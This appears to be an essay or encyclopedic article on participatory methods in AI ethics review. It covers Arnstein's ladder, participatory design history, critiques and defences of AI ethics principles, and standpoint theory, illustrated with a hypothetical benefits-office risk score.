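# Participatory and community-grounded methods in the ethics review of AI

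## What ethics review of AI is, and what it means to take part in it

Ethics review of artificial intelligence is any organised judgement of whether an AI system is acceptable. Governments and companies carry it out when they buy, build or release systems that sort or advise people, such as a score that ranks families for a social worker's visit, a camera network that matches faces, or a chatbot. Most reviewers check a system against a short list of general principles, such as fairness, transparency and respect for autonomy, though this approach has critics. The people a system affects are usually left out of the review. Participatory review includes them, whether or not they use the system themselves. Its advocates care most about marginalised groups, which have less power than others to shape the institutions that govern them, whether because of race, poverty, disability, gender or caste.

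### Forms of review and who conducts them

A single system may go through several kinds of review. An agency may commission an expert opinion from one or two academics, who read the documents, talk to the developers and write down whether they find the plan defensible. An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may affect and how. The organisation that wants the system normally writes it before deployment, often from a template. Auditors examine a system against a stated standard, often once it is running. They may be in-house staff, a hired firm, a regulator or uninvited researchers. Some organisations keep a standing board of lawyers, academics and senior staff to consider proposals. Review of chatbots consists largely of testing, in which the developer's own researchers feed the model prompts and score its answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

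These reviews also draw on documents that are not reviews themselves. Developers publish model cards, which describe what a model is for and how well it performs. Helsinki and Amsterdam keep public registers of the algorithms their city governments use, with a channel for feedback (Mushkani, *Voices in the Loop*, 2026). *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) lists audits and model cards, alongside citizens' juries, among the recent participatory tools in AI. That is a generous use of "participatory", because a developer can write a model card without meeting anyone the model affects, and the judges in most reviews are employees of the organisation or specialists it has chosen.

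Suppose a benefits office wants to buy software that gives each claim a risk score from 0 to 100, and staff will investigate any claim that scores above 80. A reviewer with a checklist asks whether the score is accurate, whether its errors fall more heavily on women or migrants, whether a caseworker can override it, whether the office has a lawful basis for using the data, and whether claimants receive notice. An office that skipped these questions could do a lot of harm.

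A claimant might start with different concerns. She might want to know whether payments stop during an investigation, because three weeks without money would leave her behind on rent whatever the investigator concludes. She might point out that people in her building change address often because landlords keep moving them on, so a score that counts a move as a warning sign will flag them. She might ask why the office is looking for overpayments when its own staff keep miscalculating what it owes her, or whether it needs a score at all. The point about addresses would be easy to add to the checklist once somebody knew about it. The question of need is harder to include because the reviewer usually gets the checklist after somebody has decided they want the system.

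The claimant knows the office's rules from being subject to them, while the reviewer has studied them. Participation is supposed to bring the claimant's knowledge into the review, but the word covers arrangements that have very little in common.

### Degrees of participation

The best-known way of telling them apart comes from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). Arnstein drew on US federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, including Model Cities, where she had been chief adviser on citizen participation. She defined it as citizen power and ranked eight kinds by how far citizens could determine the result. Here are her rungs, from the top down, each with an example from the invented benefits office.

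| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | A claimants' organisation runs the checking of claims and decides whether to use a score |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Claimants hold most of the seats on the board that approves the purchase |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Claimants and officials negotiate the terms of use, and neither side can change them alone |
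| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Two hand-picked claimants sit on a panel, and officials judge whether their advice is feasible |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | The office runs a survey and holds a public meeting |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | The office posts a leaflet about the score |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | The office sends high-scoring claimants to a class on filling in forms |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Claimants sign a letter of support for a system that nobody has explained to them |

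Consultation means asking people for their views while others keep the decision. Arnstein thought it a legitimate step, but a sham on its own, since nobody has to take the views into account. She wrote that citizens then achieve only having "participated in participation". Her examples show how organisers can settle the answer in advance. In survey after survey, poor mothers asked for small playgrounds. Most of them didn't know what else was on offer, and Arnstein suspected they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known about free health insurance. At a meeting in New Haven, officials called for a show of hands on each part of a plan that residents had not helped write, including a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

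One of her cases is slightly at odds with her argument. Planners in Denver had decided that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions in the neighbourhood instead, even though nobody had handed over any power.

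Arnstein still had reason to think this unusual, because only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities came to share significant power with residents. In all but one of those, angry residents forced the change. In Philadelphia, community leaders threatened to organise a protest against the city's grant application. They won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own organisers and planners, and a rule that no plan could go to the city council until the two sides had settled their differences. Federal law still gave the council a final veto. Arnstein knew that her ladder was crude. She wrote that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, and that a realistic version might need 150 rungs.

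Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, called Arnstein's ladder "obsolete and defective" as an analytic tool. His main complaint was that it combines a measure of public influence with approval of that influence, so a higher rung is automatically a better one. He argued that an advisory role is the right one for the public in some settings. He replaced the single scale with three questions: who takes part, how they communicate and decide, and what authority their conclusions carry.

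Participatory processes differ in who takes part, how they take part and what effect they have. Organisers may admit anyone, though richer, better educated and more opinionated people then tend to turn up. They may instead recruit from groups that usually stay away, draw names at random, or work with paid or unpaid representatives. Participants may just listen, state their preferences, bargain, or deliberate, which means exchanging reasons and sometimes changing their minds. Their conclusions may bind officials, officials may promise only to hear them, or the process may only educate the participants. These features vary independently, so a random sample of claimants could deliberate for a month and still only advise.

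Fung chose among these designs by asking what had gone wrong with ordinary decision-making. He wrote that a good forum needs no formal power if officials have only lost touch with what people think. But if the problem is injustice, and a group fares badly because it has little influence, officials will typically ignore its advice. A body meant to correct this by replacing the usual decision-makers therefore needs direct authority. His example was Porto Alegre in Brazil, where neighbourhood assemblies set priorities for the city's capital spending from 1989. Poorer residents were more likely to take part than richer ones, because the assemblies dealt with drains and housing. The share of neighbourhoods with running water rose from 75 to 98 per cent, but without a comparison city, the effect of the assemblies can't be separated from that of everything else a new government did.

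Fung's distinction also applies to the benefits office. Telling officials that their claimants move house often may be enough if they don't know it, but will probably do little if they already know and have a savings target to meet. In the latter case, Fung's position is close to Arnstein's.

### Where the methods came from

Participatory design began as labour politics. In the early 1970s, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with Norway's Iron and Metalworkers Union to give workers more say over the computers that managers were bringing into their workplaces (Kuhn and Winograd, *Participatory Design*, 1996). Some of the results resemble the findings of an audit today. According to *Participatory Design that Matters* (Bødker and Kyng, 2018), the project showed that a new production planning system at one factory would inevitably lead to more overtime, and that workers could enter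 data at the shop-floor terminals but could get no information back.

Later in the decade, a union-sponsored project called Demos sent researchers to a Swedish locomotive repair shop, where workers objected to the time that a planning system allowed for each task. According to Kuhn and Winograd, the union members and researchers together came to see the timings as a symptom of the system's underlying assumptions that the work needed little skill and that planning belonged to management. The union then did its own investigation of production and used the results in bargaining. An outside reviewer asked only to check the timings would probably not have examined those assumptions.

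The law supported the bargaining, though less than admirers of the period sometimes suggest. According to *Scandinavian Design*, Ehn's account as a participant, a Norwegian agreement of 1975 let unions appoint "data shop stewards", and a Swedish act of 1977 required employers to negotiate with the local union before making major changes in production. If the talks failed, the Swedish employer decided alone, which puts the act somewhere between consultation and partnership on Arnstein's ladder. Ehn writes that the researchers deliberately sided with the workers.

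A separate tradition, participatory action research, developed in Latin America around the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire and the Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals-Borda. Freire's central idea was *conscientization*. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) describes this as a transformation in how people understand their situation, which is quite different from collecting their preferences. Fals-Borda gave up his professorship in 1970 to work with the peasant movement on Colombia's Atlantic coast, where conflicts over land were intense. *In search of the ontology of participation in Participatory Action Research* (Díaz-Arévalo, 2022) traces his thinking from participation *for* the people, through participation *by* them, to participation *with* them, and dates the method's name to 1981. The last step came out of self-criticism, after Fals-Borda admitted at a 1977 symposium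 in Cartagena that researchers like himself had imposed their own preconceptions, largely Marxist ones, on what the peasants said. People who review an AI system on a community's behalf also risk imposing their preconceptions on what its members say.

Large institutions then took up both traditions. Birhane and colleagues write that large US companies used participatory design to get better products faster and at lower cost, whether or not the participants benefited. International aid organisations and banks did much the same with participatory research. Critics think the partner was lost in the process. Bødker and Kyng find that designers kept the Scandinavian projects' techniques, such as cheap mock-ups and role-play with future users, but largely forgot the alliance with unions and the aim of democracy at work. They add that politics was often reduced to ethics, by which they mean how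 a researcher should behave towards participants. Pandey and Saxena go further and argue that institutions could accept participatory design as a method only because it had shed its politics. In their view, participation had mattered because the union was independent of the employer.

This seems fair as history, but designers did not cause the whole loss, since the unions themselves grew weaker, as Bødker and Kyng acknowledge. Participation had also been misused earlier. Birhane and colleagues point to British rule in Africa in the 1920s, when colonial administrators governed through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from the chiefs' involvement, a practice similar to what critics now call participation-washing.

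Design justice is an attempt to bring the politics back. *Design Justice* (Costanza-Chock, 2020) opens with an airport body scanner. Before each scan, the operator presses a blue button for male or a pink one for female, and the software compares the traveller's body with a statistical norm for that sex. Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and trans, sets off the alarm whichever button the operator presses, and is then searched. A reviewer could compare the false alarm rates for men and women, find them equal, and never learn of this problem, because the comparison uses the same two categories as the machine.

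The remedy is for marginalised communities to lead design and use it to challenge structural inequality. Milder forms of co-design only invite people to propose ideas and make choices alongside professionals. Thirty people wrote the first version of the Design Justice Network's principles. One principle, as HASTAC's *Introduction of Sasha Costanza-Chock's Design Justice* summarises it, puts a design's impact on a community ahead of the designer's intentions. This approach revives the question of who is in charge, but it provides nothing like a union or a labour law, and a designer who ignores the principles breaks no agreement.

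### Four questions for any case

Readers of an account of a participatory review can ask who took part, at what stage, what they could say, and what the decision-maker had to do in response.

Who takes part depends partly on how participants are selected. Arnstein cites a government study which found that residents involved in Model Cities came disproportionately from the upwardly mobile working class, so their agreement was weak evidence of what the unemployed or the very poor thought. Likewise, consulting a charity that speaks for claimants is different from consulting the claimants themselves. The stage at which people take part also matters, because fewer options remain open later. Claimants can argue against buying the score before the benefits office signs a contract, but a year later they may be discussing the wording of the letter that goes with it.

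Participants' influence depends on what the agenda lets them address and on what gets recorded. New Haven's residents could vote for a clinic but not for a different plan. Pandey and Saxena argue that public agencies tend to record input that fits their categories, and that a demand not to deploy a system at all rarely fits.

The decision-maker may have no duty to respond to participants, may have to reply in writing, or may have to negotiate, as the Swedish employers did. The strongest duty is to accept participants' binding authority to stop or change a system, which the institution cannot set aside at will. What an institution had to do and what it did are separate questions. Denver's planners, for example, changed their programme although nothing obliged them to.

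## The case against judging AI by lists of principles

Checklists like the one at the benefits office usually start from a published statement of principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 such statements from companies, research institutions and public bodies, and coded their contents. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, five principles appeared in more than half of the statements: transparency (87 per cent), justice and fairness (81 per cent), non-maleficence, or not doing harm (71 per cent), responsibility (71 per cent) and privacy (56 per cent).

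In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles for medical ethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence and justice. The approach based on them is called principlism. Mittelstadt (2019) reports in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that AI ethics seems to have converged on much the same set. The similarity lent the AI lists some credibility, since hospitals and research committees have used the medical principles for decades.

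The AI principles resemble the four principles of medical ethics only loosely. Of the 84 documents, only 49 per cent mentioned beneficence and 40 per cent autonomy, which are two of the four medical principles, and transparency, the most common AI principle, isn't on the medical list. The sample was also limited to documents in five European languages. Jobin and colleagues found much less agreement on the content of the principles than on their names. The documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out.

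### One word, two rules

Mittelstadt calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts". People can sincerely hold conflicting interpretations of them for good reasons, and the conflict may stay hidden until somebody has to put the concept into practice. Simple arithmetic reveals the conflict over fairness.

Suppose the benefits office scores claims from 1,000 private renters and 1,000 social tenants. Of these, 200 of the renters' claims and 100 of the social tenants' claims contain a mistake. In both groups, the score flags 80 per cent of the claims with mistakes, and half of all the claims it flags are correct. So the office investigates 320 renters, 160 of whom had correct claims, and 160 social tenants, 80 of whom had correct claims.

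An official can call this fair because everyone who is flagged has the same 50 per cent chance of having something wrong with their claim. A renter whose claim is correct can call it unfair because the office investigates 160 of the 800 renters like her, or 20 per cent, but only 80 of the 900 social tenants with correct claims, or about 9 per cent.

Better programming won't fix this unless it makes the score perfect. Let *b* be the share of a group's claims that are mistaken, *t* the share of those that the score flags, and *p* the share of flagged claims that are mistaken. The share of correct claims that the score flags is then *t* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*. If *b* differs between two groups, the office can't make all three of *t*, *p* and this share equal across them, unless the score flags no correct claims or no mistaken ones. The office could reduce the share of renters' correct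 claims that are flagged to 9 per cent without changing *p*, but the score would then flag only about 36 per cent of renters' mistaken claims, against 80 per cent of social tenants'.

The official and the renter could both sincerely sign a statement in favour of fairness and still want different systems. Amsterdam's welfare department faced this kind of choice with a real score. Neither reading of fairness addresses the further problem that if the office has checked renters more often in the past, it will have found more of their mistakes, and its estimate of *b* will partly reflect its past choices about whom to check.

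### The comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt's main argument is that principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks. One such condition is that doctors and patients broadly share the aim of improving the patient's health. The law supports this aim with fiduciary duties, which oblige a professional to put the client's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and private companies owe their fiduciary duties to shareholders, so deciding what a principle requires becomes a contest between interests.

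Hospitals watch their budgets and drug companies want profits, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops those interests from overriding the patient's. He also accepts that a system built for the public sector may come with an implicit commitment to the public. That exception covers many of the systems that matter most to marginalised groups, but I would give it little weight for the benefits office, which answers to taxpayers as well as claimants. Even a fiduciary duty like a doctor's might not help the claimant, because the developer's client is the office.

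Medicine also has a long history of argument about what a good doctor does. The American Medical Association's first code, adopted in 1847, was paternalistic, with doctors expected to maximise benefits and minimise harms. Respect for patients' autonomy grew later, much of it in response to disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines, work in large teams and may never learn how their choices affected people. Their professional associations have codes, but Mittelstadt finds them short and theoretical, with little practical advice.

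This is the weakest of his four points against principles, because it is partly a complaint that the field is young. Medical ethicists arrived at their four principles after the scandals, so one could as easily conclude that AI developers should have theirs early.

Mittelstadt's point about method is harder to answer. Doctors seldom reason directly from the four principles of medical ethics, because hospital policies, precedents and ethics committees have already turned them into working rules. Each step from principle to rule needs its own justification. Everyone may agree that a score should be fair, but that gives no reason to investigate claims that score above 80 rather than above 90. Mittelstadt knew of methods for bringing values into design, including participatory design, but mostly academics had tried them, and he expected companies to drop them when they cost money.

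Researchers have since done some of this work. According to the University of Twente's *A space for reflection, dialogue and open exchange of ideas*, the AIOLIA project studied ten uses of AI in different industries and put together technical and organisational measures for each principle and for conflicts between principles. The project's findings suggest that the meaning of a principle may be much less fixed in design work than in the official frameworks. Methods that start from context have had trouble too. *Navigating many voices* favours these methods but says few developers have adopted them.

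The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can lose a lawsuit or a licence, while a software engineer who breaches the code of the Association for Computing Machinery can lose their membership but, in most countries, keep working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations made it part of their culture and actively enforced it. This is the best evidence in his paper, and it counts against unenforced principles rather than against principles as such. The legal gap has also narrowed since he wrote, at least in the European Union, whose AI Act places duties on the providers and users of some systems.

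Mittelstadt wants to keep principles. He also recommends licences for developers of high-risk systems, independent audits, case studies of working products, and more attention to the ethics of whole businesses, since individual developers can do only what their employers permit.

### The charge of uselessness

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes much further on similar material. He calls the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless.

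By meaningless he means that a company can define the principles to suit a product it has already designed. The Montreal principles call for AI to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, but a system that helps people communicate also adds to carbon emissions, which harm other creatures. Oil and gas companies promote AI in the name of sustainability. By isolated he means that the industry and the university system around the principles mostly ignore ethics. He cites interviews at five companies developing AI, where every respondent thought ethics important but none took it into account in development work. The charge that principles are toothless fits Google, which in 2019 announced an outside council of philosophers, engineers and policy experts to review its projects against its AI principles, but gave it no power to veto any of them. This seems typical, since *Politics by Automatic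 Means?* reports that only eight of the 173 sets of principles in an inventory kept by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch were binding agreements.

This evidence supports a weaker conclusion than "useless". Five companies are a small sample. Munn also relies on an experiment in which telling developers to consider the ACM's code made no discernible difference to their decisions. Mittelstadt cites the same experiment, so it shouldn't count twice, and it tested only a reminder, with no sanction behind it. Munn's further claim, that principles divert money and people from better work, depends on the two competing for the same budget. A company that gave up its ethics code might not spend the money on that work.

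His alternatives are broader work on systems of oppression and narrower work on accuracy and auditing. The broader work would bring in groups that developers rarely consult. The narrower work raises the problem of the renters again, because an auditor who checks the score for fairness has to decide which kind of fairness to measure.

### Who appears in the literature

Other critics worry less about how developers apply principles than about whose problems ethicists study. Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*. They analysed 526 of the 535 papers published between 2018 and 2021 at the two leading AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, reading each paper's abstract, introduction and closing sections. Two people independently coded 91 per cent of the papers and agreed very closely. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement,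 was above 0.9 on all three measures.

A paper counted as concrete if it dealt with an existing use of a technology, a specific group or living people, and as abstract if it relied on, for example, thought experiments, universal principles or mathematics without such a context. By this test, 272 papers (52 per cent) were concrete. The coders then assessed how far each paper dealt with AI's unequal effects on different groups. Forty per cent never mentioned such effects, 31 per cent mentioned them without much engagement, and 17 per cent discussed them substantially without making them the main subject. The rest either made them the main subject or struck the coders as inadequate, for instance because they were naive about the harm their own proposals might do.

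Papers that discussed unequal effects in more depth were more likely to name the groups harmed. Among papers mainly about unequal effects, 89 per cent named the groups, compared with 76 per cent of those with a substantial discussion and fewer than 40 per cent of those that only touched on the subject. Race and gender came up far more often than anything else. But the field was improving, as the share of papers that did not mention unequal effects fell from 61 per cent in 2018 to 29 per cent in 2021.

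The study doesn't separately count papers that neglect lived experience, so it is only indirect evidence of that neglect. A paper could be classed as concrete for comparing error rates by race in a public dataset, even if the researcher never spoke to anyone affected. The share of papers informed by affected people is therefore probably lower than the 52 per cent. The high agreement between coders shows that they applied their scheme consistently, but not that the scheme is right. Some of their judgements were political, such as classing a model of affirmative action in college admissions as inadequate because it left out past injustice. The study also covers conference papers rather than ethics reviews, though reviewers may borrow measures from such papers.

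The count also stops in 2021. In 2026, Abdullah Hasan Safir and three co-authors made a similar complaint about geography, that few papers in prestigious AI ethics venues discuss non-Western countries. Stephen Downes, who quoted them in his newsletter OLDaily (2026), agreed but asked in what field this had ever been false.

*The Forgotten Margins* is more persuasive in its close reading of what researchers did with COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica journalists published a study of racial bias in COMPAS along with their data, which many researchers then used to test ways of making such predictions fairer. Birhane and colleagues found that in most of these papers, researchers never asked what it means to "reoffend" in a society that already treats some people as more likely to be criminals, or whether a better score would leave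 Black communities better off. The discussion also left out how to help people after release. The renters' *b* has the same defect, but with COMPAS a whole literature took the number as given.

### What technologists accept as ethics work

Even if affected people's knowledge reached developers, they might not listen. Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists between early 2021 and late 2023 for *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*. Most worked for companies, and others were open-source contributors, academics or activists. The sample included 57 men, 13 women, four non-binary people and one person who declined to answer. Several described ethics questionnaires as a chore they had to finish before a release. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out the release steps for a single product, and her colleagues left the job to her from then on.

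People took ethics work more seriously when it looked like engineering. One engineer disliked filling in model cards because another person might answer the questions differently. His team was writing software to calculate the answers, and he wasn't sure that a person needed to answer them. Calculating the answers would make the cards more consistent, but it seems to leave no place for a claimant's account of her building.

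A woman of colour who worked on virtual reality had less success. The headset displayed white hands in place of hers. She asked for a choice of skin colours, and for software that people with one hand could use. She first cited research on diversity and the prospect of returning customers, then spoke from her own experience. Her colleagues said that nobody had asked for it, which Widder takes to mean that no paying customer had, and the team made the hands grey.

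Widder concludes that technologists treat numbers as authoritative but not lived experience. The headset story only partly supports this, since the research and the business case also failed, and a table of figures might have failed too. Widder also recruited partly through participants' contacts, varied his questions between interviews, and writes as someone who has organised against surveillance technology. Interviews like these can show how colleagues dismiss a complaint, but not how often they do so.

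Widder doesn't reject measurement. He gives full credit to Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, whose tests of facial recognition by gender and skin type were used in testimony to the US Congress. He proposes "humble technical practices", in which people who use numbers make clear what they can't learn from those numbers.

### The defence of principles

A defender of principles can accept nearly all of this evidence and say that it describes principlism done badly. Beauchamp and Childress meant their principles to be a starting point, which people then specify and balance in particular cases. Specifying a principle means narrowing it until someone can act on it. At the benefits office, "respect autonomy" might become "no payment stops until the claimant has seen the reason and had a chance to answer". People balance principles when they conflict, as when the public's interest in correct payments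 has to be weighed against the harm of three weeks without rent money. A reviewer who ticks a box marked "fair" has skipped both steps. What the claimant knows about landlords and addresses is clearly relevant to each of them.

On this view, some vagueness is useful. No single measure of fairness suits every use, so a principle can name the value in general terms while a more detailed rule requires the developer to choose a measure, explain the choice and publish it. The renter would then know which measure the office had adopted and could challenge it.

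A stated principle would also give her better grounds for complaint. Without one, she can say only that the score flags one in five of the renters whose claims are correct. If the office has publicly committed itself to fairness, she can say that it has broken that commitment, and officials have to dispute her figure or explain what they meant by fairness. Mittelstadt himself credits principlism with giving medicine a common language for identifying bad practice.

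*In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* offers a more modest defence of principles. It concedes that they soon run into difficulty as a starting point for detailed rules, but values their influence on professional culture, which can make people readier to follow external rules. This fits quite well with the meta-analysis of ethics codes, in which the codes worked because of culture and enforcement.

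The debate continues, partly because people mean different things by "principle". Downes (2026) argued that shared principles can't be the basis of AI ethics because they are too vague to apply, support for them isn't unanimous, and organisations that endorse them will drop them when circumstances change. Dron and George (2026) replied that they mainly disagreed with his implied definition of the word. They regard principles as starting points and orientations, which needn't be universal. This answers his first two objections better than the third. An organisation that sets a principle aside and explains why may be balancing it against other considerations, but it isn't doing that if it drops the principle whenever following it becomes inconvenient.

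Munn's complaint that principles can't be enforced applies just as much to participation. Google's council would have had no more power if its members had been people whom a face-matching system had misidentified. A benefits office can ignore a panel of claimants as easily as it can ignore a list of principles, which was Arnstein's objection to consultation.

The defence doesn't settle who should specify and balance the principles, though most of the real decisions are made in doing so. Mittelstadt writes that developers are left to interpret the principles "as they see fit". Principlists could invite claimants to choose between the two readings of fairness, but the method doesn't require an office to do this. Mittelstadt also notes that most guidelines leave the legitimacy of an application unquestioned. A claimant who wants to know why the office needs a score would have to get that question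 onto the agenda herself.

### Principles, lived realities and power structures

Groen, Sharon and Becker (2026) object in *An overview of AI ethics* that most surveys of the field cover only principles and guidelines, and so miss much of the literature. They distinguish three approaches. Writers who take the principle-based approach treat moral concerns as universal, stable, applicable across contexts and often settled in advance. Those who study lived realities look at local practices and people's everyday dealings with AI systems. Those who study power structures look at the cultural, social, political and economic conditions in which companies and governments develop AI. Groen and her co-authors argue that each approach has its own strengths and weaknesses because each has its own theories, disciplines and methods.

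The description of the first approach fits the people who write AI guidelines better than it fits Beauchamp and Childress, who think a principle settles little until someone specifies it. But the division is useful, and the benefits office example shows why a reviewer might want all three approaches.

A reviewer with a list of principles can ask benefits offices in different cities the same questions and compare the answers, though somebody wrote the questions before meeting any of the claimants. Talking to claimants would reveal the problem with addresses and what it is like to go three weeks without money. It would be much less likely to reveal that renters with correct claims face twice the risk that social tenants do, because no claimant can see other people's scores. The reviewer needs the office's data to find that difference.

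Someone analyzing power would ask who ordered the score, who profits from it, and why the office looks harder for overpayments than for its own mistakes. They might well recommend not buying it, a conclusion checklists seldom lead to. If the office buys the score anyway, the analysis is little help in setting the threshold. The analyst could also do all this without consulting any claimants, and impose a theory on them much as Fals-Borda admitted doing to the peasants he worked with.

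Advocates of participatory review appeal mostly to lived realities and power structures. Their case is easy to make when a claimant reports a fact the office didn't know, such as why people in her building keep moving. But they need a further argument when she says the score is wrong and an official with the same facts disagrees. Many look for that argument in standpoint theory and relational ethics.

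## Why the experience of marginalised groups might count as moral evidence

A claimant who objects to the benefits office's score could give three different reasons for listening to her. She knows things about its effects that the office doesn't. The office is going to use it on her, so she should have a say. And for decades the office has wrongly made rules for people like her without asking them, and it should make up for that. Advocates of participation often don't distinguish between these arguments from knowledge, legitimacy and repair. The distinction matters little when the office is only deciding whether to invite her, but it matters more when the office has to decide who else to invite and what to do if they all say no.

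### Twelve seats on a panel

Suppose the office sets up a panel with twelve seats. If it wants knowledge, it should look for people who have seen different parts of the problem, such as a renter whom an earlier system wrongly flagged, a parent who has been through an investigation, and a housing adviser who has never claimed benefits but has handled 200 appeals. Numbers hardly matter, since one person who can explain about the addresses is enough. The panel's conclusions are evidence, and the office can set them aside if better evidence turns up.

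The argument from legitimacy is that people should have a say in decisions that bind them, whether or not they have special knowledge. Panel members would then be elected or drawn by lot from all claimants, so the housing adviser would lose her seat, and most members might have no complaint about the office. Their verdict would carry weight even if it were mistaken, as an election result does. But marginalised claimants would get no extra weight, because the score binds a banker who has lost his job as much as anyone else.

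It is also hard to decide who should have a say. Political theorists disagree about whether it should be everyone a decision affects or only those who have to obey it. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the wider version would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Taxpayers would certainly get a vote at the benefits office. The narrower version favours claimants, since the office uses the score on them and not on taxpayers in general.

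The argument from repair depends on history. The US Social Security Act of 1935 left domestic workers out of old-age and unemployment insurance. In 1940, almost 60 per cent of employed Black women did domestic work, according to *Learning from the Outsider Within* (Collins, 1986). An office with that history might owe seats to the people it excluded, or to organisations that speak for them, even if they knew no more than other claimants and made up a small part of the caseload. It might owe them more than an equal vote, such as a veto over any rule that repeats the exclusion. A new office that has excluded nobody would owe no seats on this ground, and a seat is a poor remedy for someone who is owed money.

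### What standpoint theorists claim

The argument from knowledge has the most developed theory behind it, standpoint theory, which feminists worked out from Marx's ideas in the 1970s and 1980s. Hartsock (1983), in *The Feminist Standpoint*, begins with Marx's account of wages. In the market, an employer and a worker look like two free people agreeing a price, but inside the factory the employer gives the orders and the worker can expect only harsh treatment. Hartsock then follows the worker home, with a woman walking behind him carrying the groceries and the baby. She thought that women's responsibility for housework and children gave them a vantage point on male power, much as factory work gave workers one on capital.

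She broke the idea of a standpoint into five claims. People's material lives shape and limit what they can understand about society. If two groups lead opposed lives, their views will be opposed too, and if one group rules the other, the rulers' view will be partial and distorted. Nobody can dismiss that view as simply false, because the rulers can make everyone live by it. The oppressed therefore have to struggle for their own view, through analysis and through what they learn in trying to change things. Once they achieve it, their view exposes existing social relations as inhuman and points beyond them.

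The claim about power fits the benefits office well. Once the office treats frequent moves as a sign of high risk, a claimant who moves often has to keep letters from every landlord and explain herself at interviews, whether or not the category makes sense. She may even come to think that moving house is suspicious.

Collins studied a position she called the "outsider within". Black women who worked in white people's homes saw the family close up but never belonged to it. Collins recounts how Judith Rollins, who spent six months as a domestic worker for her research, was eating lunch in the kitchen one day when her employers carried on a conversation as if she weren't there. Rollins took out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes, and they showed no sign of noticing. She learned a good deal from this, which her training must have helped her do, and also found it one of the strongest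 affronts to her dignity. Collins thought that Black women shared a standpoint whose outlines might not be clear to them, and that Black women intellectuals could help clarify it.

Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, explains why careful method cannot replace the experience of marginalised groups. When different researchers repeat an experiment, differences in their values tend to show up as differences in their results, which they can then correct for. Repeating the experiment does not reveal values they all share. For example, reviewers who have never claimed benefits could check one another's work without anyone asking why a change of address counts as a warning sign. Harding therefore proposes starting from the lives of marginalised people. These lives supply the problems and the research agendas, "not the solutions", which may lie in what policymakers believe and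 do. Harding adds that the thinker does not have to belong to the group, citing Hegel, who was not a slave, and Marx, who was not a proletarian.

If an outsider can start from claimants' lives, a reviewer could do so through good interviews, without including any claimants in the review. The argument from knowledge may therefore support only better research, which is slightly awkward for advocates of participation.

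*Why Standpoint Matters* (Wylie, 2003) argues that a workable standpoint theory can't assume that all members of a group share some essence, or that a marginal position automatically brings better knowledge. It distinguishes a person's social location, which shapes what they know, from a standpoint, which is a critical awareness of that shaping and takes work to achieve. Whether a given position helps with a given question therefore has to be investigated. In one of Wylie's examples, Mexican factory workers know intimately how managers use discipline to get the most out of them, but may not know why the factory moved to Mexico from West Virginia.

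Wylie's main illustration is Blanche, a Black domestic worker in a detective novel by Barbara Neely, who solves a murder partly by listening to employers who take her for a fool. Because a novelist can make her detective right, Blanche only shows how a marginalised position might help someone understand a situation. Archaeology is a better test. Wylie reports that women were largely responsible for research on women and gender in the field, yet nearly half of those at its first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism. Their social location seems to have contributed to the research even without a commitment to feminism.

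Wylie's *What Knowers Know Well* (2011) discusses a case in which people had to work for a standpoint, the 1999 report on women in the School of Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report began in 1994, when three tenured women compared their experiences. They had never discussed the subject with one another and weren't sure their experiences were typical. A committee then gathered data on matters such as salaries and laboratory space, which showed a pattern that none of the three could have established from her own career.

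### Being disbelieved and being lost for words

People can also know something but fail to convey it. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) distinguishes two ways this wrongs them. One is testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Fricker's example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The white jurors won't take his word over a white woman's, even though the evidence supports him.

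People suffer hermeneutical injustice when they can't make proper sense of their own experience because society lacks the concepts for it. Those concepts are missing partly because people like them have had little say in forming the ones society uses. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor had repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, the office asked why she had left, and it turned her down when she could say only that her reasons were personal. The term "sexual harassment" came into use after she and other women met and found that they had similar stories.

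The official who handled Wood's claim needn't have been prejudiced. Believing her wouldn't have helped, because she couldn't yet say what was wrong. A survey with fixed questions would have missed the harm too. If the benefits office wants to learn of harms that nobody has named, it should probably let claimants talk among themselves before they meet any officials.

### Starting with those worst affected

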